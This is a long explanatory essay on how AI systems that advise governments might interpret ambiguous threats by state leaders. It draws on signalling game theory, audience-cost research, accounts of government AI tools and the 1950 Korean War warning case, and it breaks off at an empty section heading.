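# How AI systems advising governments should interpret ambiguous signals from state leaders

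## What the problem is and the ideas needed to follow it

State leaders often make threats, promises or offhand remarks that leave other governments unsure what they intend. Foreign officials then have to judge whether any action will follow and whether to prepare for it. Diplomats and intelligence analysts have long done this work, and some governments now give them AI software to help. This software includes language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language. An advisory system is AI software that helps officials interpret events or choose a response, while people make the decision.

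In an invented case, two neighbouring countries are quarrelling over fishing, and the coast guard of one has detained three trawlers from the other. On Monday a reporter asks the president of the trawlers' country what happens next. The president smiles and says, "Maybe we just close the strait. We could do it by Friday." The other country gets most of its fuel by tanker through that strait, and its foreign ministry has four days to work out what the remark means. At least six readings are possible.

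| Reading | What the president is doing | What the neighbour would sensibly do |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | Getting a laugh, with no thought of acting | Say nothing in public, since a formal protest would turn a quip into a dispute |
| Trial balloon | Seeing how others react before deciding | Object fast and firmly, together with other countries that use the strait, because silence looks like consent |
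| Bluff | Making a threat without intending to carry it out, to get the trawlers back | Keep the trawlers and spend little on preparations |
| Strategic ambiguity | Staying vague on purpose, because a clear yes or no would cost something | Plan for both outcomes, and avoid demanding a public answer that might come back as a yes |
| Slip of the tongue | Saying "the strait" but meaning, for instance, one harbour | Ask quietly through the embassy and give the president's staff a day to correct the record |
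| Commitment | Announcing what the country will do, and meaning it | Reroute tankers, fill the fuel reserves, call allies and open talks before Friday |

A response that suits one interpretation of a signal can do harm if another is correct. A loud protest is the right answer to a trial balloon, but it may push a president who was joking or misspoke into defending the idea. Rerouting tankers is prudent if the threat is real, but if it is a bluff, rerouting them shows the president that bluffing works.

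### Why the readings overlap

The president may not have decided anything, so there may be no true row for the ministry to find. Someone with perfect access to the president's mind on Monday might find no plan either to close the strait or to leave it open.

The remark also has several audiences, and it can be a commitment to some and a bluff to others. Voters in the fishing towns hear a promise, the neighbour hears a threat, the president's own navy wonders whether to ready ships, and insurers start repricing cargo coverage. The president may have said "by Friday" for the fishing towns and "maybe" for the insurers.

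The smile lets the president decide later what the remark meant. If markets fall and allies complain, aides can say it was a joke. If a crowd cheers the line at a rally on Tuesday, the president may repeat it seriously to test support for the idea. By Thursday, after a few more repetitions, backing down would carry an audience cost, the damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for retreating from a public statement. Closing the strait might then be easier than backing down, even for a president who never wanted to close it. The neighbour's reaction also influences what the president does, so acting on one interpretation of the remark can help make that interpretation true or false.

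A single label such as "bluff" is therefore a poor answer from an advisory system, because what the president meant may differ from what the country will do. The president may be sincere but fail because the navy lacks the ships, or may be insincere but later feel forced to act. Anyone can check whether the strait is open on Friday, but not what the president was thinking on Monday. It is more useful for the system to estimate the probability that the strait will close by a given date, and to revise that estimate as the president repeats the remark or stops making it and as ships move or stay in port. Ignoring the remark as mere talk is not a safe default, because even a statement that the speaker risks nothing by making can be informative when speaker and listener share some interests.

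Governments sometimes decline to choose a label. In 2021 Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader and a senior party official, condemned military exercises by South Korea and the United States. Yoo reported in *Ministry of Unification, "No Prejudice on Kim Yo-jong's Criticism Statement"* that South Korea's Unification Ministry, which handles relations with the North, would not prejudge the intent of the statement and would prepare for all possibilities. The ministry's official added that the statement repeated a position the North already held, which is a comparison with the record and requires no guess about Kim's private thoughts.

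### Base rates, false alarms, misses and calibration

Numbers make such comparisons more exact. Suppose the neighbour's ministry has records of 50 earlier threats by various leaders to close a waterway, and the leaders carried out four of them (the figures, like the strait, are invented). The base rate is the share of statements of a given kind that speakers have carried out, which here is 4 in 50, or 8 percent. It is a sensible starting point before anyone studies the president's tone.

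The base rate depends heavily on which statements are counted as the same kind. Suppose ten of the 50 threats named a date and leaders carried out three of those, while the other 40 threats led to one closure. The base rate is then 30 percent for threats with a date and 2.5 percent for threats without one, so "by Friday" deserves more attention than the smile. But ten cases are thin evidence, since one different outcome would change the 30 percent to 20 or 40.

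Suppose the ministry prepares whenever a threat names a date and dismisses all other threats. Applying this rule to the archive gives these results.

| | Leader acted | Leader did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Threat named a date, ministry prepares | 3 | 7 |
| Threat named no date, ministry dismisses it | 1 | 39 |

A false alarm means treating a statement as serious when it was not. The rule produces seven false alarms among the 46 threats that came to nothing. A miss means dismissing a serious statement, and the rule misses one of the four. It is right in 42 of 50 cases, or 84 percent. A ministry that dismissed every threat would be right in 46 cases, or 92 percent, but would miss all four closures. When serious statements are rare, a ministry can therefore score well on accuracy by never raising the alarm. Preparing for all 50 threats would eliminate misses but produce 46 false alarms. How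 far to go in either direction depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which cannot be determined from archives.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an advisory system gives each of the ten dated threats a 30 percent chance and leaders carry out three, the system is well calibrated on that group. If it had given each a 70 percent chance, it would have been badly overconfident. One Friday isn't enough to judge calibration, because the strait staying open is compatible with a forecast of 5, 30 or even 70 percent. If 8 percent of the threats in the archive were carried out, a system that gave 8 percent to every threat would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help identify the dangerous ones. The usual methods of scoring probabilities therefore also reward distinguishing threats that are carried out from those that aren't.

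All these counts make leaders look less serious than they were, because they record only whether leaders carried out their threats. Suppose the neighbour releases the trawlers on Wednesday and the strait stays open. The archive then lists another threat that was not carried out, although the president may have been entirely serious and not acted because the threat worked. An advisory system that learns from such a record would also underestimate how serious leaders are.

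### Known uses in government

*AI and expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. An AI advisory system adds another delegation, from the analyst to the software.

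The clearest public example of software for reading foreign leaders is a CIA chatbot. According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article from January of that year, the agency had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It supports an older practice, in which teams of analysts combine secret and public information into profiles that predict how a leader will behave. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, cited the chatbot as an example of fast, cheap deployment and said it had gone into production. The article does not report how often the virtual leaders respond as the real ones would. Nover pointed out in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA did not disclose the underlying technology,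 whether contractors had worked on it or how it keeps the conversations secure.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described wider plans to build AI "coworkers" into the agency's analysis platforms, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They will help draft key judgments, edit text, check drafts against the agency's professional standards and flag trends. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That is hard to reconcile with AI helping to draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment. In the case of the strait, "the president probably does not intend to close it" would be a key judgment, and an analyst who edits an AI's draft of that sentence starts from the AI's interpretation of the president's intent.

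Ellis also said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much of the work AI did. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*, but Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as having no human involvement. Defense One's wording fits either version. Neither Defense One nor SCSP reports what the document was about or mentions the simulated leaders.

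That summer, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) spoke in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* of widespread adoption of AI at the agency and of taking "smart risks", and added that "only people can decide which path to follow." He did not discuss how to interpret foreign leaders.

Diplomats also use AI tools. BABL AI's *State Department Unveils Enterprise Data and AI Strategy to Transform U.S. Diplomacy* describes StateChat, a chatbot that more than 45,000 of the department's personnel use, and Northstar, which analyses the global information environment. The Technology Modernization Fund, a US government programme, put $18.2 million into expanding the use of generative AI in the Foreign Service for writing and research. According to the fund, the department's staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. Cables are the formal reports in which diplomats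 pass on what they learn at their posts, which can include how a president delivered a line and how the audience reacted. An AI summary that keeps the words about the strait but omits the smile is already an interpretation of the remark, even if nobody asked for one.

South Korea is building a more specialised AI system, dedicated to diplomatic work. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the three-year project in May 2025, in *Full-Scale Launch of "AI in Diplomacy"* (2025). The country's central bank had already tried to infer a leadership's policy from text. *The Bank of Korea Analyzes North Korean Economic Journals Using AI*, by Kim Eun-byeol, reports that in 2020 the bank's researchers used AI to analyse the titles of 2,757 papers in a North Korean economics journal. They concluded that the North was pursuing reform and opening internally while presenting itself as closed. The titles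 of journal papers are weak evidence of what Kim Jong-un intends. But the bank published what it had counted, so outsiders know more about its analysis than about the CIA's chatbot.

It is reasonable to assume that officials ask systems like these to interpret leaders' ambiguous remarks. Assuming that a system's interpretation has already changed what a government did would be bolder, since none of these accounts describes such a case. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), which introduces a journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, likewise begins with the prospect of such systems being used in those decisions.

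### Yarhi-Milo's warning

In a November 2026 opinion essay in TIME, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warned that AI may strengthen leaders' existing biases because it can repeat their assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis."

This could happen in the invented case. The neighbour's prime minister has long thought the president a blusterer, and asks the advisory system why the president is bluffing. A system that accepts the premise will collect reasons to think the threat is a bluff: earlier threats that came to nothing, the smile, the damage that a closure would do to the president's own ports. Each reason may be accurate, but the prime minister becomes more confident without learning anything that distinguishes a bluff from a commitment. Simulated leaders could produce the same effect less visibly. The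 CIA has not said whether it builds them from its own profiles. If it does, a virtual president's answers will reflect how analysts already believe the real one thinks, so they cannot count as independent support for the profile.

Misplaced trust would make this worse. Speakers at the summit where Ellis appeared raised automation bias, which SCSP describes as people's tendency to trust an AI's confident output even though an adversary may have tampered with it. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) asked how to tell a president who is in control from one who merely endorses a machine's conclusion. She answered that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use" and that the more powerful people are, the more it matters that others hold them to account. She also cautioned that when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe its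 answer came from that source. So if an advisory system cites an embassy cable for its reading of the strait remark, someone has to read the cable to check that it supports that reading.

Others expect more good than harm. An essay in Lawfare assumes that a president will eventually use an AI model, and argues that AI would have improved American intelligence in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and perhaps predicted Soviet actions better. Nobody can test that, but it is fair to compare AI with human advisers. The CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, as the essay notes, and human staff can also tell leaders what they want to hear. Yarhi-Milo's point about authority still holds, however. A prime minister can discount advice from a minister known throughout the cabinet as a hawk, but it is harder to discount a slant in the software's answer that came from the prime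 minister's own question.

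## When words that cost nothing carry information

The president's remark about the strait was cheap talk, the economists' term for a message that doesn't bind the speaker or directly change what anyone gains or loses. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, called it a confusion to ignore such messages because a bluffer could use the same words as a serious speaker. People respond to talk, and speakers care about the response. If a false impression would lead the neighbour to do something that also hurts the president, the president has a reason to stay fairly close to the truth.

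### Crawford and Sobel's model

How much a message can reveal depends on how far the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows this in a model with two players. The sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender can lie without penalty, and the receiver cannot check the message.

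In the case of the strait, the president is the sender and knows how resolved the country is. Resolve runs from 0, for a president who would drop the matter, to 1, for a president who would close the strait whatever the consequences. The neighbour thinks every value in this range is equally likely. It chooses how strongly to respond, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the response to match the president's true resolve. The president wants a somewhat stronger response, and the difference is the bias, b. With a bias of 0.05, a president whose resolve is 0.30 wants the neighbour to respond at 0.35. The president does not want a response of 1, because a neighbour that was certain of a closure might call in allied warships instead of releasing the trawlers.

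In the standard version, which Jiang (2025) sets out in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. If m is the president's resolve and y the neighbour's response, the payoffs are:

- President: −(y − (m + b))²
- Neighbour: −(y − m)²

The president cannot credibly report an exact number here. If the neighbour believed whatever number it heard, a president whose true value was 0.30 would say 0.35. The neighbour would learn to subtract 0.05, the president would then say 0.40, and the numbers would soon carry no information.

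Messages can stay informative if they are few and broad, because exaggerating then requires a large jump. Suppose the president has three phrases: "we are disappointed", "there will be consequences" and "we could close the strait". The neighbour knows the range of resolve behind each phrase and responds at the middle of that range. If the middle phrase brings a response of 0.30 and the strongest brings 0.73, a president whose resolve is 0.30 and who wants a response of 0.35 does better with the middle phrase, which falls short by 0.05, than with the strongest, which overshoots by 0.38.

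The boundaries between the ranges lie where a president would be indifferent between two neighbouring phrases. At a boundary a, the response that the president wants, a + b, must be halfway between the responses to the two phrases. It follows that each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.05, the difference is 0.2. Three ranges of width w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 must add up to 1, so w is about 0.133.

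| Phrase | President's resolve | Neighbour's response |
|---|---|---|
| "We are disappointed" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "There will be consequences" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "We could close the strait" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A fourth phrase would not fit, because even if the lowest range had no width, the other three would take up 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than the whole scale.

The strongest phrase is therefore the vaguest. A president with slightly below-average resolve, at 0.47, uses the same words as one who is set on closing the strait. The mildest phrase covers a range of resolve only a quarter as wide.

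The next table repeats the calculation for other biases. The last column gives the reduction in the neighbour's average squared error compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias b | Most phrases possible | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

At b = 0.25, the upper of two ranges would have to be wider than the lower by 1. That is the length of the whole scale, which leaves no room for the lower range, so the president's statement can't carry any information.

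Several assumptions limit what a foreign ministry can do with this. The neighbour has to know the president's bias, which real ministries can only estimate. The rule about strong words also depends on the direction of the bias. A leader preparing a surprise attack wants to seem less dangerous than they are, so the mildest statements become the vague ones. There is also always another equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by leaving), in which the president babbles and the neighbour pays no attention. Farrell and Rabin found it absurd to expect this between people who share a language and have some reason to be honest. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. According to Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), Crawford and Sobel argued informally for expecting the most informative equilibrium, and later theorists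 gave that some formal support.

The mathematics has held up, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) had to repair the proof of one theorem. The main prediction has held up too. In the laboratory experiments described in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, messages carried less information when the players' interests diverged. But senders consistently revealed more than the model predicts, so a reader who relied on it alone would trust messages slightly too little.

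Leaders can also convey more when they are discussing several issues. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer learns nothing from "Both are excellent," but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a president who exaggerates about everything might be believed when saying that the trawlers matter more than the fishing boundary, since stressing one demand plays down the other. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* draws on this line of work and cites a result by the economist Marco Battaglini that, with several issues and more than one informed speaker, listeners can sometimes learn everything.

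### Farrell and Rabin's two tests

Besides describing how resolved they are, leaders often say what they will do, which they can still change. Farrell and Rabin proposed two tests for these statements of intent. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker would want others to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose patrol boats from two rival countries are heading toward each other in fog, and one captain radios, "I will pass to the south." If the other captain believes this and steers north, passing to the south is the safe course, so the message is self-committing. A captain who planned to pass to the north would not want the other to believe the message, so it is also self-signaling. Because it has both properties, even bitter rivals can believe it.

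A speaker may want to keep a promise if it is believed, yet also want it believed when planning to break it. Farrell and Rabin give an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to believe it, since that raises the rabbit hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the message should persuade nobody. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but suspected that talking would help anyway. An offer by both coast guards to withdraw from the disputed waters could have the same structure.

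"We will close the strait by Friday" fails both tests. If the neighbour believes it and releases the trawlers, the president has nothing left to gain from a closure. If the neighbour instead reroutes its tankers, a closure does less damage to the neighbour and just as much to the president's own ports. And a president who is bluffing wants to be believed as much as a president who is serious. Most threats fail both tests. Their words can still give a rough indication of resolve, as in the three-phrase example, but a president who wants the neighbour to take the literal claim seriously has to add something to the words.

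### Tying hands and sinking costs

Leaders usually add a cost to their words. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they cannot recover, for instance by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they fail to follow through. The usual example is a public threat that would bring an audience cost if the leader backed down.

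Suppose getting the trawlers back is worth 10 to a bluffing president, and sending the fleet to sea for a week costs 12. The bluffer will not spend 12 to gain 10, but a president who values winning the dispute at 30 will send the fleet. The neighbour can therefore learn something about how much the president cares from seeing the fleet leave port. It learns nothing from a gesture that costs 1, because either president would make it.

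Now suppose the president instead makes the threat on national television and would lose 12 in support by backing down. A president who means the threat loses nothing by broadcasting it, but a bluffer may have to choose between losing 12 and closing the strait. A sincere leader therefore loses less by tying hands than by using the other kind of signal, and leaders in Fearon's model do better on average when they tie their hands. This also makes war more likely, because a leader who has tied their hands may prefer fighting to backing down. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal.

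Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a government pays for mobilising its army whatever happens, and that mobilising also improves its odds of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive. When Slantchev included both effects in a single model, bluffing became possible again. So ships leaving port should make the neighbour more confident that the threat is genuine, but not certain.

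A country that isn't bluffing may still send no costly signal. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a strong country that expects to fight. Showing its strength could get it a better deal, but if war comes it would rather have been underestimated, so it may deliberately avoid sending a costly signal. An advisory system that lowered its estimate that a threat was real each day the opponent's fleet stayed in port would do worst against an opponent planning a surprise.

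### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

Fearon's theory of public threats depends on audiences punishing leaders who back down. The main direct evidence for this comes from surveys. The political scientist Michael Tomz gave people descriptions of imaginary crises and varied what the leader had said and done. Respondents judged leaders harshly for making a threat and not carrying it out, even after Tomz took their own policy views into account. They explained that such leaders were inconsistent, incompetent or no longer credible.

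Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubted that survey evidence of a penalty for backing down tells us much about real politics. Survey respondents are told about the broken threat, whereas news coverage may hardly mention it. They also cited a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which the penalty shrank dramatically when a president could justify backing down with new information.

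Snyder and Borghard then searched for audience costs in international crises since 1945. They concentrated on democracies that had threatened authoritarian states, and chose cases that should have favoured the theory, with clear ultimatums or an aroused public. They found no case in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway and then punished the leader for not following through, which would have been the most convincing evidence. Publics cared about the policy and about national honour, whether or not the leader had made a threat.

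The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is weak evidence for the theory, even though President Kennedy made public threats and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. About 70 percent of Americans already wanted tougher measures against Cuba before they learned of the missiles. Kennedy had warned in September that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviets deployed offensive missiles there, without saying what he would do. When they did, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, noted that the government had promised only to act, and that a blockade or closer surveillance would count. Kennedy did feel some pressure from the warning, since he privately regretted it. But Khrushchev seems to have paid little attention to that pressure, so it probably did little to persuade him.

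President Clinton's threat to invade Haiti in 1994 succeeded although only 31 percent of Americans supported the intervention. If anything, voters were more likely to punish him for carrying out the threat than for dropping it.

Leaders also leave themselves a way out. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a new commitment for the leader. Leaders typically kept the time, place or response vague, partly because they were still learning how far the other side would go. Vagueness can also serve other purposes, such as creating a risk that events will slip out of control, which the strategist Thomas Schelling saw as a threat in itself.

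Defenders of the theory reply, following the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, that leaders who fear punishment will avoid threats they might have to drop, so researchers will rarely see anyone punished. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can observe the consequences. Their cases are strong evidence that audience costs seldom decide a crisis, but weaker evidence that such costs do not exist, because the hedging they describe is also what one would expect from leaders who feared being punished for backing down.

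Snyder and Borghard report that leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always resolved to fight. A statement that names an action, a trigger and a deadline is unusual and deserves more weight than a warning of "grave consequences", whether leaders avoid clear threats for fear of voters or out of ordinary prudence. Some of the leaders who issued ultimatums used them to justify an attack they already wanted, and in such cases meeting the demand may not prevent the attack.

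### Evidence that costless diplomacy changes beliefs

A demand can reveal resolve even if making it requires no sacrifice and creates no audience cost. In the bargaining model from Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, a less resolved country hesitates to copy the large demands of a more resolved one because it might end up with less than it could have had.

In an invented example, the president can demand the trawlers alone, worth 1, or the trawlers and new fishing rights, worth 2. The neighbour grants the small demand 90 percent of the time and the large one 30 percent of the time, and otherwise gives nothing. A president who would never fight averages 0.9 from the small demand and 0.6 from the large one, and so makes the small one. A president who would rather fight than settle for the trawlers alone values fighting at, say, 1.2. For that president, the large demand averages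 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.44, while the small one brings at most the 1.2 from fighting. Only the more resolved president makes the large demand, so the neighbour can infer resolve from it. The inference fails if the neighbour is likely to give in to large demands, because then presidents who would never fight will make them too.

*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examines millions of online bargaining exchanges and finds this kind of trade-off. Sellers who listed items at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. A round price is a free way to signal that the seller is in a hurry, and patient sellers don't copy it because they don't want the lower offers. The comparison with state leaders is limited, because a failed online sale doesn't risk war.

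In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested threats under much less favourable conditions. They paid students to play a game in which a defender faced eight challengers, one after another. Each challenger decided whether to enter the defender's territory, and the defender decided whether to fight. One third of the defenders were strong and gained by fighting. The rest were weak and earned 70 points for fighting a challenger but 160 for giving way. Challengers did not know which type they faced but could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

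The students played five repetitions without communication. Tingley and Walter then had each defender send every challenger a message saying whether the defender would fight. Only that challenger saw the message, and the two met only once in each repetition, so a defender lost nothing by lying. In theory, every defender should threaten and every challenger should ignore the threat. Defenders did threaten 91 percent of the time, but many challengers heeded the threats. In the first round, 83 percent of challengers entered when there was no communication, and only 38 percent entered after a threat.

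The effect faded quickly. In the second round, threats still cut entry from 100 to 52 percent against defenders nobody had yet challenged. After that, threats stopped deterring challengers, and by the later rounds challengers who received one were slightly more likely to enter. Challengers relied on a defender's past actions once they could see them.

Threats also seemed to affect the defenders who made them. The same weak defenders were on average 16 percent more likely to fight in the first round when they could send messages, although this result falls just short of statistical significance. Tingley and Walter suggest that some people dislike lying or want to act consistently with what they have said. If leaders are similar, bluffing could make them slightly more likely to follow through.

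The experiment was small, with only 16 challengers in the main comparison. Everyone played the silent version first, so some of the change might come from practice, although Tingley and Walter found little sign of learning in the silent rounds. The participants were also undergraduates, not heads of government. Still, the result undermines the confident claim that private threats between opponents never have any effect. It also suggests that such threats matter most at a first encounter, before either side has a record. A new president's remark about the strait would be one such case.

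A speaker's record also matters outside the laboratory. Tingley and Walter cite Anne Sartori's study of military disputes between 1816 and 1993, which found that diplomacy could change an opponent's mind only if the speaker had already established its credibility through the costly use of force.

The closest evidence on real diplomacy comes from archives. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers to leave West Berlin. Actions influenced policymakers' perceptions more than public or private words did. Private messages, which theorists had often dismissed because leaders risk little by sending them, were more precise signals than public statements.

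Katagiri and Min explain this by the amount of information that reaches officials, who struggle to pick out real signals from the noise. A public speech adds to that noise, while a private message goes to a particular person about a particular matter. Software that reads every speech has less trouble with the volume, but if it is limited to public sources, it will miss the more precise private messages. The study measures what persuaded officials, who can be wrong, so it does not establish that private Soviet messages were more truthful.

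### Reading a statement

An AI adviser can judge any feature of a statement by how many times more often it appears when a leader is serious than when a leader is bluffing. Multiplying the prior odds that the leader is serious by this ratio gives the new odds. In the invented archive of threats to close waterways, the base rate is 8 percent. If 60 percent of serious leaders send their ships to sea and only 10 percent of bluffing leaders do, the ratio is 6, and seeing the ships leave raises the estimate from 8 to 34 percent. A gesture that both groups make equally often leaves the estimate at 8 percent.

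An expensive act can be strong evidence of a leader's intent because a bluffer would have to bear the same expense. Public statements are stronger evidence when the audience already wants the leader to be tough and would notice a retreat, and weaker when the wording leaves an easy way out. A private message deserves attention if it is specific and comes from someone whose earlier messages proved accurate. But a deceiver can also use a private channel, and can more easily deny the message afterwards.

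The two sides' interests determine how much words alone can convey. If both countries fear an accidental collision, the neighbour can largely believe what the president says about the positions of patrol boats. It should put much less trust in the president's statement, made the same afternoon, about being ready to close the strait. An advisory system should therefore judge each leader's trustworthiness subject by subject rather than assign a single honesty score.

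Vivid language has a low ratio, because a colourful threat is no harder to make than a dull one. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, President Eisenhower said that the United States would use tactical atomic weapons to defend two small groups of islands "just as you would use a bullet or anything else". Snyder and Borghard recount that he changed course after protests at home and abroad. He told his national security team that a war over the islands would be undesirable, and sent an admiral to propose that the Chinese Nationalists withdraw their troops. A system that scored the threat by its wording would have rated it near the top of the scale, where the neighbour in Crawford and Sobel's model learns least about the speaker.

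Repetition also misleads. Suppose a system treats the remark about the strait as weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.5, and then finds it in five news reports. If it counts each report separately, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times and raises its estimate from 8 to about 40 percent. But all five reports describe the same remark, so the system should count it once, which raises the estimate to under 12 percent. Even if the president repeats the remark, that adds little evidence, because a bluffer would probably repeat it too. The repetition becomes informative if something changes, for example if the president drops the "maybe" or says it to the navy's commanders instead of a reporter.

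## Two warnings dismissed as bluffs: China in 1950 and Egypt in 1973

In October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned that China would act if American troops entered North Korea. In 1971 and 1972 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt set deadlines for settling his country's conflict with Israel, by war if necessary. American and Israeli officials thought war unlikely, but China and Egypt both attacked. In each case the officials had heard the threats and knew that troops were gathering, so their main mistake was in how they interpreted this information.

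### How Zhou's warning reached Washington

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By late September, a United Nations force under the American general Douglas MacArthur had routed the invaders, and President Truman had to choose between stopping at the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, and advancing north to unify the country. According to Ovodenko's study of the American archives, *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007), Truman authorised MacArthur on 27 September to cross the line, but only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or was "expected" to. The advance therefore depended on an estimate of Chinese intentions.

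Zhou first warned in public. *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950), in the Hong Kong newspaper the China Mail, reported his statement that China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour. Washington had no diplomatic relations with his government, so he needed a go-between to send a more specific message. On the night of 2–3 October he called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar.

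In the Chinese record of their talk, the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou told the ambassador that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not sit by and would *guan*, a verb that can mean anything from concerning oneself with a matter to taking charge of it. Panikkar objected that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, while his own government would need 18 to receive his telegram and do anything useful. Zhou answered that this was the Americans' business.

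On 5 October Webb (1950), the acting secretary of state, sent American embassies a much more definite version, in which China would send troops to help defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The Chinese record contains no explicit promise to send troops or exemption for South Koreans, although Zhou's threat does mention only Americans. Beijing published that record 40 years later and may have edited it, so it is unclear whether Panikkar reported Zhou's words accurately or spelled out what he took them to mean. Either way, an advisory system that analysed the wording of Webb's telegram would have been analysing a paraphrase of Zhou's words.

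### Why officials doubted it

Many State Department officials distrusted Panikkar, and the CIA had already rejected earlier warnings from India because it considered the Indian government biased against American actions in Korea. Yet few other people could have carried the message. When Washington asked its embassies about Chinese intentions, the ambassador in Sweden, Butterworth (1950), replied that according to the Swedish foreign ministry, only the Indian representative in Beijing seemed to have more than formal contacts there. Panikkar had also been more reliable than his critics assumed. Ovodenko notes that on 20 September Panikkar had seemed to confirm the CIA's view that China was not yet fighting in Korea, while warning that crossing the parallel might change this. If he had only wanted to frighten the Americans, he would probably have left out the first part.

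The timing also looked suspicious. The UN General Assembly was about to vote on operations in North Korea, which gave China a motive to bluff. Alan Kirk, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the warning a "ploy".

Above all, officials thought China was too weak to want this war. It had just come out of a long civil war and had hardly any air force. Many officials also regarded it as a Soviet satellite, so they took Soviet restraint in Korea as a sign that China would hold back too. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said Chinese intervention would be "sheer madness". He and his colleagues had carefully considered what China would lose by fighting, but gave much less thought to what its leaders expected to lose by not fighting. British intelligence suggested on 4 October that Mao Zedong and his colleagues saw American troops in North Korea as a grave threat to their new regime. Acheson believed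 public assurances of peaceful intent had dealt with such fears. Meanwhile, the American navy was protecting Mao's rivals on Taiwan, and American planes had hit targets in Manchuria, the Chinese region bordering Korea, apparently by accident.

Henderson (1950), the ambassador in India, added that hesitating in the face of China's threats might encourage it to intervene. That can be good advice against a bluffer, but it gives no reason to think that China was bluffing.

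A few officials disagreed. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs, under O. Edmund Clubb, wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia, thought it was probably a bluff but recommended sending only South Korean troops north of the parallel. His advice shows that an official could think a threat was probably empty and still want to change the plan.

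### The estimate of 12 October and what followed

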